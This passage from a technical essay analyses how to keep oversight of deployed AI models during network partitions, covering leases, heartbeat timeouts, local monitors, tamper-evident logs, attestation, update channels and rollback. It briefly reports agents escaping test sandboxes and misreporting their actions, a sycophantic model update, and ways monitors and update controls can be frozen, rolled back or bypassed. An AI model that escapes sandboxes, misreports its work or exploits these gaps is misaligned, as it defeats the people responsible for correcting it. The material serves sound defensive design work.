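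An intermittent connection could repeatedly move a system up and down these steps. Some of the definitions that Stolte and colleagues reviewed require a fail-safe system to stay in its safe state until something outside the system resets it. The hospital's server could similarly wait for a new license and for a staff member to confirm the change. Otherwise the queue might switch between two sorting methods several times an hour, and staff could overlook a scan that kept changing position.

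### Exemptions for critical uses

Stopping a system can kill people who depend on it, including people who never chose to use it. The patient in the delayed ambulance in San Francisco may never have taken a robotaxi. A regulator or vendor might therefore want to exempt systems in critical uses and let them run until contact returns.

Almost any operator could ask for such an exemption. A bank could argue that people need its payment system to buy food, and a chatbot company could argue that some of its users are in crisis. Both claims might be true. Operators would also have a reason to put a model into a critical role just to make it harder to switch off. The exempt systems would be the ones where a faulty or compromised model could do the most harm.

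Nobody can check a claim for an exemption during a partition, so the authorizer has to decide on exemptions in advance. It could limit each one to a named function and a fixed time, and require the operator to test a fallback first. The hospital might get 12 hours for ranking emergency head scans but only five hours for everything else. These conditions would be a small burden on an honest hospital, which needs a fallback anyway, and would make a false claim more burdensome. The conflict would remain, because an outage could last longer than 12 hours.

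An attacker may also want to force a system into its reduced mode. Web browsers used to retry a failed secure connection with an older form of encryption so they could still reach old websites. In 2014, Google researchers published an attack called POODLE, in which someone on the same network made the first attempts fail and then exploited a flaw in the older encryption. Browser makers responded by removing the fallback.

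An attacker could block the license of an AI controller on the power grid and then break into the older software that replaces it. To prevent this, the older software needs the same access controls, logs and security updates as the main system, and no step in the switch should give anyone new permissions. Emergency accounts with shared passwords break this rule, although staff may need some way to log in when the normal login service is unreachable.

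### Keeping the function, not the model

One reply to the case for exemptions is that the essential function needs to continue, but this AI model doesn't have to perform it. The hospital needs urgent scans to be put first, which a person or another system could do.

Stolte and colleagues give an example from car steering. Two electric motors turn the wheels, and motor A develops a fault and stops applying force, so the motor itself is fail-safe. If motor B can supply all the force the car needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If B is weaker but still strong enough for safe driving, the steering is fail-degraded. The hospital's model can be treated like motor A, so the vendor can insist that the model stop without contradicting the hospital's insistence that sorting continue.

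A good fallback also makes a shorter lease affordable. In the earlier cost model, each hour without the hospital's model cost $10,000, and the best lease was about five hours. If a fallback cut the hourly cost to $2,000, the best lease would shorten to 2 × ln(2.4), or about an hour and three-quarters. The total yearly cost would fall from $70,000 to about $37,500, not counting the cost of the fallback. A hospital that wants protection from both overruns and outages may therefore gain more from a better fallback than from an exemption.

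This argument is weaker if the hospital can't carry out its fallback plan. After the model has sorted scans for a year, the night shift may be smaller and its staff out of practice. If hundreds of hospitals lose their licenses at once, they may all call the same freelance radiologists, just as Waymo's cars all needed the same remote workers. The hospital could run one night a month without the model and measure how long urgent scans wait. It should sometimes choose a busy night, because staff who keep up on a quiet night may still fall behind on a busy one.

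Some AI systems may control processes too fast or complicated for people or ordinary software to take over. An operator could keep a backup model ready, either from another vendor or an older version of the same model. Either backup could share the original's fault, since models often learn from similar data. If no independent replacement exists and the process can't stop safely, the operator shouldn't connect it to a model whose permission can lapse. The operator then has to consider whether the process should be run at all by a model that nobody can withdraw remotely.

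## Monitoring when reports stop arriving

While the link works, the hospital's vendor can monitor its model through telemetry, the readings a machine automatically sends to its supervisor. The simplest reading is the heartbeat, a signal sent at regular intervals to show that the machine is running. If no heartbeat arrives within a set time, the timeout, the vendor's software raises an alarm. With a shorter timeout, the vendor learns of a broken link sooner but gets more false alarms.

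### Choosing a timeout

Suppose the hospital's server sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds, or 8,640 a day, and the network loses each one with a probability of 1 percent, independently of the others. A false alarm after k misses occurs when one heartbeat arrives and the next k are lost, which happens on average 8,640 × 0.99 × 0.01^k times a day. The table also shows the totals for a vendor with 300 hospitals.

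| Alarm after | False alarms, one hospital | False alarms, 300 hospitals | Time to notice a real break |
|---|---|---|---|
| One miss | 86 a day | 25,700 a day | Up to 10 seconds |
| Two misses in a row | One every 28 hours | 257 a day | 10 to 20 seconds |
| Three misses in a row | One every 117 days | 2.6 a day | 20 to 30 seconds |

If heartbeats are lost independently of one another, waiting for one more miss delays the alarm by ten seconds and removes 99 percent of the false alarms. But real networks tend to lose messages in bursts. If the same 1 percent of heartbeats went missing in one-minute bursts of six, the three-miss alarm would go off about 14 times a day, each time for an outage that ended within a minute.

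Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines, waits longer. Each machine sends a heartbeat about every 10 seconds by default, and the control plane marks a machine as unreachable after 50 seconds without one, according to Kubernetes' *Node Status*. If heartbeats were lost independently of one another, a healthy machine would be wrongly marked about once in 3,200 years, so the long wait mainly protects against bursts of lost heartbeats.

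With more frequent heartbeats, a monitor would detect a break sooner, but Bhayani warns in *Heartbeats in Distributed Systems* that very short intervals make it react to brief congestion. Frequent heartbeats also add traffic, especially if each one contains a full report. Kubernetes' *KEP-589* proposes sending full status reports only every five minutes, or within ten seconds of a change, with small heartbeats in between. Such a heartbeat therefore shows very little about what the machine's model is doing.

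The right timeout also depends on what the alarm triggers. The vendor's software could record a possible outage after 30 seconds, and staff could phone the hospital after five minutes. Five minutes is less than 2 percent of the hospital's five-hour lease, but half of the ten minutes allowed to the AI controller on the power grid.

### What silence suggests

Missing telemetry is evidence that something has changed, but it doesn't show what. Kubernetes marks a machine "not-ready" if it reports a fault, but if the machine stops reporting, Kubernetes marks it "unreachable" and lists its status as unknown.

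When a machine's status becomes unknown, Kubernetes waits 300 seconds by default before it can start a replacement copy of the machine's work elsewhere, according to AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*. Kubernetes can't stop the original copy over the broken link, so both copies may run at once.

The vendor can use the hospital's record of outages to estimate how likely a hostile cut is. In the earlier cost model, the hospital had 12 ordinary outages a year and one hostile cut a century. When the link first drops, the odds are therefore 1,200 to 1 that the outage is ordinary.

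After a day of silence, the chance that a hostile cut caused it depends on how long ordinary outages last. If their lengths follow the exponential distribution, an ordinary outage of more than a day happens once in 13,600 years, so the chance of a hostile cut is about 99 percent. If they follow the long-tailed distribution, day-long outages happen about once a decade, and the chance is about 9 percent. These figures assume that every hostile cut lasts longer than a day.

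A link that drops within an hour of a recall notice is suspicious, because an ordinary outage has only about a 1 in 730 chance of starting in any particular hour. In the hospital's case, the link dropped the night before the vendor discovered the fault, so nobody could have cut it in response to that discovery. The vendor can also check whether other machines at the hospital are reachable. An ordinary internet failure is more likely if the whole building is offline than if only the model's server is unreachable.

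### Seeing, deciding and acting

Supervising the model involves three jobs. Someone or something has to see what the model does, decide whether that is acceptable, and act on the decision. A vendor often does all three from its own offices, so it loses all of them when the link breaks. Most of this work could move to the hospital:

| Job | What can move to the hospital | What needs the link |
|---|---|---|
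| Seeing | Recording inputs, outputs, file access and network traffic | Comparing results with other hospitals |
| Deciding | Applying written rules and running tests with known answers | Using new evidence or changing the rules |
| Acting | Blocking a request, isolating the server or stopping the model | Telling outside companies to reject the model's requests |

When a hospital's AI system loses its network connection, the easiest part of monitoring to move on site is observing the system, since the hospital's equipment can record far more detail than anyone would want to send over a network. Deciding how to respond is the hardest part to move, because a local monitor can apply only the rules it already has.

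Detection and response need to move to the local site together. If a local monitor detects a dangerous action but can only alert the vendor, it can't stop the action while the link is down. The vendor could give each alert a deadline and a default action. For example, if nobody answered an alert within ten minutes, the monitor could stop the model from reordering the queue.

### Local watchdogs

The oldest local monitor is the watchdog timer, a small circuit that counts down and restarts a computer if the count reaches zero. Working software regularly resets the count. If the software freezes, the resets stop and the computer restarts. The resets are a heartbeat signal that travels only across a circuit board, so a broken network doesn't affect them.

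However, a watchdog timer can't detect whether the software is doing its work well. The hospital's model could rank life-threatening bleeds as routine all night while its program reset the timer on schedule. Detecting these errors requires a monitor that checks the model's output.

Engineers can protect such a monitor from administrators and AI agents on the main server by putting it in a separate trust domain, meaning hardware with its own software and passwords that the main server can't change.

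### NVIDIA Sentry

In September 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA published a design of this kind, the Open Agent Safety Platform (NVIDIA, 2026). The release followed reports from several AI companies that agents had broken out of test environments and that some had misreported what they did. The platform combines two layers of protection, OpenShell and Sentry.

OpenShell is software that runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited access to files and other programs. *How NVIDIA OpenShell Reference Architecture Secures and Governs AI Agent Workloads at Scale* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a supervisor program outside the sandbox that checks the agent's outgoing requests against a policy. A separate gateway manages the policies. If the supervisor lost its connection to the gateway, it could presumably keep applying its current policy, but nobody could send it a new one.

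Sentry runs on separate hardware, the BlueField-4, which is roughly a network card with its own computer. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) explains that the card is on the only path between the agent's server and the AI model that directs the agent. Sentry can therefore inspect and block messages between the two without relying on the agent to report its own behavior. It also reads the server's memory to see what is running there.

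An earlier post by NVIDIA describes the tools behind this design. One of them, Argus, checks the hashes of running programs against a list of expected hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if somebody alters the program. Another tool, Vault, checks each attempt to open, read or write a file, and can block it. NVIDIA says that monitoring, enforcement and telemetry continue even if an attacker takes over the main server.

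The effect of losing the outside link depends on whether the break separates the agent from the model. If the model is hosted outside the hospital, the agent can't reach it and receives no further instructions. If the agent and the model are both in the hospital, they can keep working, and Sentry can still inspect the messages between them.

According to Lockwood's *vera bluefield 4 stx*, Argus reports to an external security platform, while Vault and a network tool called Flow can enforce policy themselves. If that platform is outside the hospital, Argus alerts can't reach it during a partition, but Vault can still refuse access to a file.

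### Logs for later inspection

A monitor that can't send its records can store them until the link returns. The vendor then needs to know whether anyone has changed them. NVIDIA says that Sentry provides a tamper-evident trace of an agent's activity, meaning one in which later changes can be detected. A common way to build such a log is a hash chain:

1. The monitor writes an entry with a number, the time and a description of the event.
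2. It calculates the entry's hash and includes it in the next entry.
3. While the link works, it regularly signs the latest hash and sends it to the vendor.

If someone changes entry 400, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 401. The forger could recalculate every later hash, but the chain would then not match any later hash the vendor already had, so everything written before the last hash the vendor received is well protected.

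Entries written during the partition are less secure because the vendor has no copy of their hashes, so their security depends on the monitor's signing key staying secret. After every entry, the monitor can calculate a new key from the old one and then erase the old one, so that someone who steals the current key can't forge earlier entries.

If somebody deletes the last hundred entries from a hash chain, the remaining chain is still valid, so the monitor also needs a hardware counter that goes up with each entry and can't go down. The monitor should write an entry every minute even when nothing happens, so that a period of inactivity looks different from a period without monitoring.

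Storage limits how much detail the log can hold. If the hospital's model reads 200 scans a day and each scan takes up 100 megabytes, copies of the scans would fill a 500-gigabyte disk in 25 days. Recording just the model's ranking and a hash of the scan, at two kilobytes per scan, would add 400 kilobytes a day. An auditor could later use the hash to confirm that a scan in the hospital's archive was the one the model read. The vendor also has to decide in advance whether the system should overwrite the oldest entries, stop recording or stop the model when the log is full.

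After the link returns, an auditor can draw only limited conclusions from the log:

| What the auditor finds | What it shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An unbroken chain that matches the vendor's last hash and the counter | Nobody changed or removed entries, if the key and counter stayed secure | Whether the monitor saw everything |
| Consecutive numbers with a gap in time | The monitor wasn't writing entries | What the model did during the gap |
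| Missing numbers | Entries have been lost | Whether the cause was a disk fault or a person |
| No record of the model running | The monitor saw no activity | Whether a copy ran on another machine |

Doctors can use the log to reduce the harm from an overrun, though it can't shorten the overrun itself. If the faulty model ranked 37 head scans as routine after the vendor decided to stop it, doctors can find those scans in the log and read them again.

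### Old attestations

The vendor may also have an attestation of the server's software from before the break. Suppose it requested this report at 8:00 pm with a new nonce, the reply arrived a second later, and the link failed at 8:05. The nonce shows only that the report was current at 8:00. If someone restarted the server with different software at 9:00, the old report would still have a valid signature but would be out of date.

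Another attestation after the link returns shows what the server is running then, but not whether somebody changed the software during the break and changed it back. Many servers have a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), whose signed reports include a count of restarts. If the count is the same before and after the break, nobody restarted the server in between. This rules out a software change that needed a restart, but not one made while the server was running. The log of a monitor that regularly checks programs in memory, as Argus does, could help detect that kind of change.

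### Who controls the monitor

A serious objection to local monitoring is that whoever controls the site may also control the monitor. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes a Zero Trust setting for BlueField cards that prevents the main server's administrator from changing the card but leaves the data center's administrator in full control of it. Those two administrators may work for different companies in a cloud data center, but they could be the same person in the hospital.

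A monitor under the hospital's control can protect the hospital from its own AI agent, but it gives the vendor much less protection from the hospital. Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about governing models in use. Fifteen of the twenty methods in Ansari's review rely on technology already in commercial use, but they are ready to use only if whoever deploys the model cooperates. Blycha and colleagues add that rules written only by the deploying organization can limit what an agent can access without settling whose authority it acts under.

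Air-gapped customers often refuse to send any telemetry. A defense ministry might worry that even the number of requests per hour would reveal when it was planning an operation. Because the vendor never expected regular reports from these customers, it can't learn anything when none arrive.

When reports stop arriving, one option is to send an inspector to read the log and request a new attestation on site. The customer could insist on an inspector with a security clearance who tells the vendor only whether the system passed. However, inspections can take a long time to catch a problem. If they happen every 90 days, a problem that starts at a random time goes unnoticed for 45 days on average. Unannounced visits at random times, equally frequent on average, would take an average of 90 days to find it, but the customer couldn't prepare for them.

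The vendor could also supply the monitor in a sealed case and keep the administrator's password. The seal can show at the next inspection that someone has opened the case, although it can't stop them from doing so. The monitor can also erase its signing key if it detects tampering. The customer may reasonably object to having another company's sealed device in its most secure room. The vendor could partly address that objection by letting the customer examine the hardware and software before the case is sealed.

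The vendor can also require reports in its contract. An air-gapped customer might have to sign a monthly statement saying which version it is running and whether anything has gone wrong. Unlike a missing heartbeat, a missing statement is a breach of contract, and a false one could expose the customer to a lawsuit. This gives a customer such as a hospital a strong reason to be honest, but it does little against a thief who never signed the contract or a government that no court can compel.

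## Updating and rolling back disconnected systems

A vendor that finds a fault in its model has to stop the faulty version and replace it. Before the hospital's server installs a replacement, it has to check that the files come from the vendor, especially if the link is down and they arrive on a storage device that several people have handled. A signature shows who released a file but not whether the file is current, so if the vendor recalls version 8, the signature on that version remains valid.

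### How a secure update channel works

The Update Framework is a widely used design for distributing software safely. Uptane adapts it for cars and, according to its standard, could also serve medical devices. Both designs divide the power to sign among four roles with separate keys, so a thief who steals one key can't take over the whole update channel.

| Role | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that all the roles use |
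| Targets | The name, size and hash of each file to install |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of the current Targets files |
| Timestamp | A short notice identifying the latest Snapshot file |

Every signed file also has its own version number and expiry date. At the hospital, an update would work like this:

1. The server downloads any new Root files. Each needs signatures from keys in the Root file before it.
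2. The server downloads the Timestamp file and rejects it if it has expired or has a lower version number than the last one.
3. The server checks that the Snapshot file matches the Timestamp file, and that the Targets file matches the Snapshot file.
4. The server downloads the model and checks its size and hash against the Targets file.

Uptane also requires two separate sources to agree on each update. An automated service called the Director chooses the files for each car, and people sign the full collection of approved files with keys kept offline. An intruder who takes over the Director can choose among approved files but can't add a new one.

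The Update Framework's *Security* lists the attacks that such a channel must withstand. In a rollback attack, an attacker offers the server an old version with a known weakness, and the server rejects it because its version number is too low. In a freeze attack, an attacker keeps sending files the server has already received, to hide newer versions from it. The expiry dates limit how long this works. In a mix-and-match attack, an attacker combines genuine files that the vendor never released together, such as new weights with an old safety filter. The Snapshot file prevents this by listing which versions belong together.

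### Why a partition resembles a freeze attack

Suppose that at 10 pm the hospital's server fetches a Timestamp file that is valid for 24 hours, and the link fails at 11 pm. At 8 am the next day, the vendor recalls version 8. Until 10 pm that night, the server still has a valid file that identifies version 8 as the latest. After that, the server can detect that its information is out of date, but it can't determine whether the vendor has recalled anything.

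A freeze attack would leave the server in the same position as a partition would. The only difference is that during a freeze attack the server keeps receiving old but valid files, so nothing seems wrong until they expire, while during a partition it receives nothing. Deliberately blocking the traffic has a separate name in Uptane, a drop-request attack.

The Update Framework aims only for a disconnected machine to recognize that it may be missing updates. Under Uptane's rules, a car's computer that finds an expired update notice abandons the update and reports a possible freeze attack, but keeps running the software already installed. Keeping the software running is sensible for brakes, but it means that an expired notice won't stop a recalled model. To stop the model, the vendor must also make its permission to run expire, as a lease does.

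### Carrying an update to the site

The server checks the files themselves, so they can arrive by any route. Uptane's standard gives the example of a carmaker that recalls a faulty keyless-entry device and sends USB drives to owners and dealers.

Expiry dates complicate deliveries by hand. If the Timestamp file expires after one day and the courier takes two, the server will reject the update. The vendor could sign a week-long Timestamp file for the drive, but anyone who copied that file could then use it to hide newer updates from the hospital until it expired.

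The vendor may also have changed its signing keys while the hospital was offline. If it has changed them twice, the drive needs both new Root files, because the server can check each file only with keys from the previous one. Uptane's standard lists missed key changes among the problems that affect vehicles after a long time offline.

A recall notice is much smaller than a model. A short signed notice fits in a QR code, which can hold nearly three kilobytes. The vendor could send the code to a staff member's phone, and the server could read it with a camera. This needs only a working mobile network and someone willing to help.

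### Versions that only go up

Security engineers want version numbers only to rise, because old versions often have weaknesses that attackers know about, but engineers recovering from a bad update want to return to an earlier version. By default, Uptane's best-practice guidance forbids this. A car's computer rejects any signed list with a lower version number than the last one, and any software with a lower release number than the software it would replace.

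These checks work only if the machine has a reliable record of the last number it accepted. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a flaw in go-tuf, a program based on The Update Framework. For every role except Root, go-tuf compared new version numbers with zero instead of the last accepted number, so the check always passed. An owner could cause a similar failure by restoring an old copy of the disk.

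An anti-rollback counter prevents a device from loading old software by keeping the lowest permitted version number in hardware that can only increase it. The design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) uses such a counter to stop owners from loading old chip software that lacks a license check. The counter doesn't block a flawed version that is newer than the one installed. If a server has been offline since version 5, and version 6 has a flaw that version 7 fixed, somebody could still install version 6 on it. Petrie therefore wants manufacturers to test every release thoroughly before they sign it.

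Some chips store the counter in tiny fuses that they can burn but not restore. Petrie estimates that an AI chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits in this kind of memory. If each increase burns one fuse, a hundred fuses last about eight years at one increase a month, but less than two years at one a week.

In what The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack, an intruder raises the version numbers so far that every later genuine update looks like a rollback. Uptane's software can recover when the vendor replaces certain keys, because it then deletes the files containing the inflated numbers. A hardware counter has no equivalent remedy, so the vendor should take particular care to guard the keys that can raise it.

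### Going back under a new number

Vendors usually solve this by releasing the old model again under a higher version number. If version 8 is faulty, the vendor signs the unchanged weights of version 7 as release 9. The version number still increases, even though the server goes back to running the earlier model.

Uptane's guidance recommends this approach but calls it cumbersome, because someone has to fetch the offline keys to sign the old files again. Uptane advises against the simpler option of giving every version the same release number. The machine could then move freely between versions, but an intruder who took over the Director could install any obsolete one. As a compromise, a vendor can raise the number only when an older version would be dangerous to run.

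The hospital can't receive a new signature while the link is down, so it can roll back only if it already has a copy of an earlier version, a signature that its server will accept for that copy, and a rule for when to use it. Engineers call such a copy "last known good", though it is known to be good only as of the last contact.

The copy also saves time after the link returns. Downloading 100 gigabytes of weights over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes more than two hours. If the weights are already on the disk, the server has to download only the newly signed files, which total a few kilobytes.

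### When to use the older copy

Apertis, a Linux-based system for devices such as car electronics, is designed so that devices technicians can't easily reach can recover from a failed update by themselves, even if they lose their connection. But because an attacker could trigger a rollback to bring back an old weakness, Apertis allows one only during an upgrade. Once a version has started successfully, the device never goes back to an earlier one, since a later failure to start probably has an outside cause that older software wouldn't fix.

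This rule handles an update that won't start. The hospital's version 8 started and has ranked scans for three weeks, so the rule would keep it in place. The hospital needs a different trigger for rollback, such as the end of the model's lease or a failed test on old scans with known diagnoses.

### Two versions on the hospital's server

Suppose the hospital's server stores versions 7 and 8. When the vendor released version 8, it also signed the weights of version 7 as release 9. The server may use release 9 only if the license for version 8 lapses, and for at most 12 hours. The vendor renews this fallback permission each time it renews the main license.

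The link drops at 11 pm, just after a renewal. Version 8 has a five-hour lease for ranking scans, so it stops ranking at 4 am. The server checks the hash of version 7, tests it on old scans and loads it. The vendor finds the fault in version 8 at 8 am, four hours after that version stopped ranking scans. If the link is still down at 4 pm, version 7 stops ranking too, and the server sorts scans by the referring doctor's urgency rating. Highlighting has a week-long lease, so version 8 would keep highlighting scans unless the rule moved that job to version 7 as well.

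The server can't tell which version, if any, the vendor has recalled since the link failed:

| Recalled since the link failed | If the server runs version 8 | If the server runs version 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Sound model | Sound but older model |
| Version 8 | Faulty model | Sound model |
| Version 7 | Sound model | Faulty model |
| Both | Faulty model | Faulty model |

The older version is often safer because more people have had time to find its faults. Suppose the vendor has a one in 1,000 chance of recalling a three-week-old version on a given day, and a one in 10,000 chance of recalling one that hospitals have used for six months. Switching to the older version then makes the server ten times less likely to run a version recalled that day. But if the vendor released version 8 to correct a serious error in version 7, the hospital would be safer sorting scans without either.

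The fallback also lengthens the overrun when the vendor wants every version to stop, for example because a legal order covers the whole model or because both versions share a fault. The longest overrun for ranking is then 17 hours instead of five.

An attacker could cut the link, wait five hours and break in through a weakness in version 7. The vendor can reduce this risk by separating the weights from the software that runs them. The server could then go back to the old weights but keep the latest security fixes, provided the vendor had tested the two together.

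If version 8 turns out to be sound, the vendor will have to sign it again as release 10 before the server accepts it, because loading release 9 raised the counter.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

A bad update can disconnect the machines that need the correction. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows, and the company regularly sends it small files describing new kinds of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released a faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. A bug in the program that checks such files before release had let it through. When the security software read the file, it tried to use memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed.

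CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024) reported Microsoft's estimate that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Machines that were offline for the whole 78 minutes were unaffected because they could not download the file.

The crashed machines needed a network connection to download the corrected file, but many crashed again before they could get it. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) advised customers to restart each machine, preferably with a network cable, because a wired connection starts faster than Wi-Fi. If the machine still crashed, somebody had to start Windows in a limited mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Machines with encrypted disks could also need a recovery key. Customers with virtual machines could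 instead restore a copy saved before 04:09.

Before the crash, many CrowdStrike customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the main security software, but not on the small, frequently released files, one of which caused the crash. CrowdStrike has since promised to release these files in stages, starting with a few machines, and to test whether it can reverse them. An AI vendor could make the same mistake by testing new weights for weeks while sending new prompts or filter rules to every hospital at once.

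In a staged release, the vendor should treat a missing report as a possible failure. If ten hospitals install a new version and three stop reporting, the seven good reports don't show that the update is safe, because it may have crashed the servers at the other three.

Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery* describes a Windows 11 feature for machines that repeatedly fail to start. Such a machine can start a separate recovery system, connect to the network and look for a fix. The feature is off by default on computers that companies manage, and without a connection Windows can only try a local repair. The hospital's server likewise needs a small recovery program that model updates can't break and that can access the older version.

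### Rollbacks of hosted models

In an early rollback of a widely used hosted model, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update had done well in automated tests and a small group of users had liked it, although some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI recognized the problem only after the public had started using the model. A disconnected hospital can't draw on reports from other users, so a version that the vendor has already withdrawn may still pass the hospital's own tests.

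A rollback at OpenAI in 2026 failed for a different reason, though it involved an internal service's settings rather than a model. OpenAI (2026) reports that an incompatible configuration disrupted ChatGPT and other products from about 1:59 am Pacific time on 25 July. Engineers restored the old configuration by 2:50. But a bug had prevented them from properly blocking the bad one, so an automated program reinstalled it, causing a second disruption from 4:24 to 4:58. At the hospital, a program that automatically installs the newest stored version could undo a rollback in the same way, and nobody from the vendor would be able to intervene. The server should therefore block the faulty version before it loads the older one.

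Sometimes the weights aren't the problem. In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
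| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April |

Each change affected different users at different times, which made the cause hard to find even with full access to the machines. Anthropic found no fault in the systems that ran the models, so restoring old weights would not have helped. A last-known-good copy should therefore include the prompts, settings and surrounding software as well as the weights, or the hospital could load version 7 and get the same errors.

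### What restoring the weights leaves in place

Many AI agents keep notes between tasks. If a faulty version wrote in its notes that headaches after a fall are usually harmless, an older version restored in its place would read the same notes and might follow them. OpenAI found that in some cases, ChatGPT's memory of its users made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general. The vendor could label each note with the version that wrote it, so that staff could set aside version 8's notes and keep the rest. Without labels, staff could select notes by date, but would lose sound notes along with bad ones.

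Databases are also hard to roll back. The hospital could restore its scan database from a backup made before the vendor installed version 8, but this would erase three weeks of genuine patient records. The hospital would do better to use the log to find the faulty rankings and correct them one by one.

A rollback also doesn't cancel accounts the agent created or credentials it gave to sub-agents. Restoring a full backup of the server could make this worse by bringing back an old list of authorized users, including people whose access the hospital has since withdrawn.

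The agent may also have sent emails, moved money or ordered supplies. Loading the old weights does not undo these actions, so staff have to deal with them separately.

### Compensating transactions

Compensating transactions are new actions that offset earlier ones. Database engineers use them when a job's steps take effect separately and they can't cancel the whole job at once. They write a compensating action for each step in advance and, if the job fails partway, run those actions in reverse order.

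Suppose the hospital's supply agent wrongly orders 400 boxes of dye for scans, books a refrigerated van and reserves space in a storeroom. Staff would release the space, cancel the van and then cancel the order. If they canceled the order first and the connection then failed, an empty van might still arrive.

Each compensating action should be safe to repeat, because a sender that gets no reply can't tell whether its request arrived. The hospital can safely send "cancel order 5512" twice, but if it sends "refund $8,000" twice, it may receive $16,000.

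Compensation has limits even when every message arrives. The supplier may charge a fee, or may have turned away another customer who needed the dye. Staff who email a correction can't make the recipient forget the original message. If a faulty ranking delayed treatment for a brain bleed, correcting the record won't reverse the injury. Designers should require a person's approval, or a much shorter lease, for actions that nobody can offset later.

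If the link fails just after the agent places its order, staff can't use that link to cancel it, and the supplier may ship the dye before the link is restored. Someone could phone the supplier instead, if the log records what the agent ordered. Orders still waiting on the hospital's server are easier to cancel because staff can delete them. The faulty version of the agent shouldn't do any of this work, since it may repeat its errors.

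### When sites return on different versions

After a regional outage, the vendor's hospitals may be running different versions of its software. Uptane, a framework for updating software in cars, includes a way to check what each machine has installed. A car sends a signed list of its installed software, with the hash of each file and a nonce or counter. Uptane's Director repository compares the list with its own inventory and chooses a set of files that work together.

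The hash matters because version numbers can mislead. Two hospitals might both report release 9 although one has a damaged copy or its staff have retrained the model on local scans. The vendor could sort the returning sites like this:

| What the site has | Likely explanation | What the vendor does |
|---|---|---|
| Version 8, stopped | Its lease ended and it had no fallback | Blocks version 8 and sends an older model |
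| Version 7, running as release 9 | The fallback worked | Renews its license |
| Version 6 | It missed earlier updates | Sends any missing Root files, then a newer model |
| An unknown hash | Damage, local changes or tampering | Withholds a license until someone has inspected it |

Before installing anything, the vendor should copy the site's logs and the agent's notes, because installation may overwrite evidence of what happened. The vendor should restore the model's ability to act outside the hospital last, after staff have dealt with any saved-up orders.

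If all 300 hospitals needed 100 gigabytes of weights at once, the vendor would have to send 30 terabytes, which would take almost seven hours over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. The vendor could send the models to the busiest emergency departments first. Uptane also allows updates that contain only the differences between two versions, but these are not much smaller than the full file if retraining has changed most of the weights.

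A hospital with several servers has to keep them consistent with each other. Uptane's guidance suggests two-phase commit for machines with enough storage to roll back. A coordinating computer asks every machine to prepare the update, and tells them to install it only if all report that they are ready. This works only if the coordinator is trustworthy and doesn't fail permanently. If the hospital's internal network breaks after some servers have received the order to install, the others can't tell whether to install the update too.

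Finally, the hospital has to reconcile scores from different versions. Version 7 might score an urgent scan 70 out of 100, while version 8 scores it 90. If the queue contains scores from both, it may put a routine scan ahead of a bleed even though each version ranked its own scans correctly. The server should rescore every waiting scan with the version the vendor has approved, and doctors should recheck the scans that have already left the queue.

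## Model weights on the customer's own machines

A hospital that has a model's weights, suitable chips and electricity can run the model unless the model also requires something the vendor can withhold, such as a decryption key, a signed license or help from the vendor's engineers. AI companies now sell several kinds of on-premises deployment, which differ widely in how much control the vendor keeps.

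### Claude in AWS AI Factories

On 2 December 2026, AWS and Anthropic began offering Claude models inside customers' own data centers. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026), the customer provides space and power, and AWS installs and operates the machines, which it calls an AI Factory. Prompts and answers stay in the customer's building. The Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian energy company Petrobras are among the interested organizations. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way.

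An AWS AI Factory is in the customer's building, but AWS allows only its own staff to operate the machines. Customers manage the factory through the console of its parent Region, one of AWS's own groups of data centers, while inference can run entirely inside the factory. If the link to the Region failed, the model might keep answering prompts with nobody able to replace it.

*Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that neither company describes running an AI Factory without a network. AWS does tell customers that the racks in Outposts, another of its on-premises products, rely on their parent Region and that it did not design them for disconnected operation. AI Factories may or may not have the same limitation.

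Cornelißen also found no statement about who owns the weights or whether a customer could take them elsewhere. New models arrive when AWS releases them in its Regions, and the vendors decide which countries get which models.

AWS promises "Zero Operator Access", meaning that its staff can't read what customers send to the model. This protects the customer's data, but it doesn't prevent AWS from withdrawing the service. Cornelißen concludes that the product does much more to control who sees customers' data than to ensure they could carry on if the vendor no longer wanted, or was no longer allowed, to supply them.

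### Connected and air-gapped Gemini

Google sells its on-premises cloud in connected and air-gapped versions and offers its Gemini models on both, according to *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026). One connected product runs Gemini on a single server in the customer's building. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* explains that the customer buys and maintains the server and Google manages the software.

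The model runs in a confidential virtual machine, a closed-off part of the server whose memory the processor encrypts. The server needs a constant internet connection so that Google can check that nobody has altered the protected software, a process called attestation. According to Google Cloud, if the attestation heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the protected machines shut down until the heartbeat resumes.

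This works like a 30-minute lease. With the earlier hospital figures of 12 outages a year averaging two hours each, about nine would outlast the lease, and the model would be off for about 19 hours a year. Lapses and overruns would cost about $192,000 a year, compared with $70,000 for a five-hour lease. Google presents the heartbeat as a security check and doesn't say whether it would withhold one to recall a faulty model.

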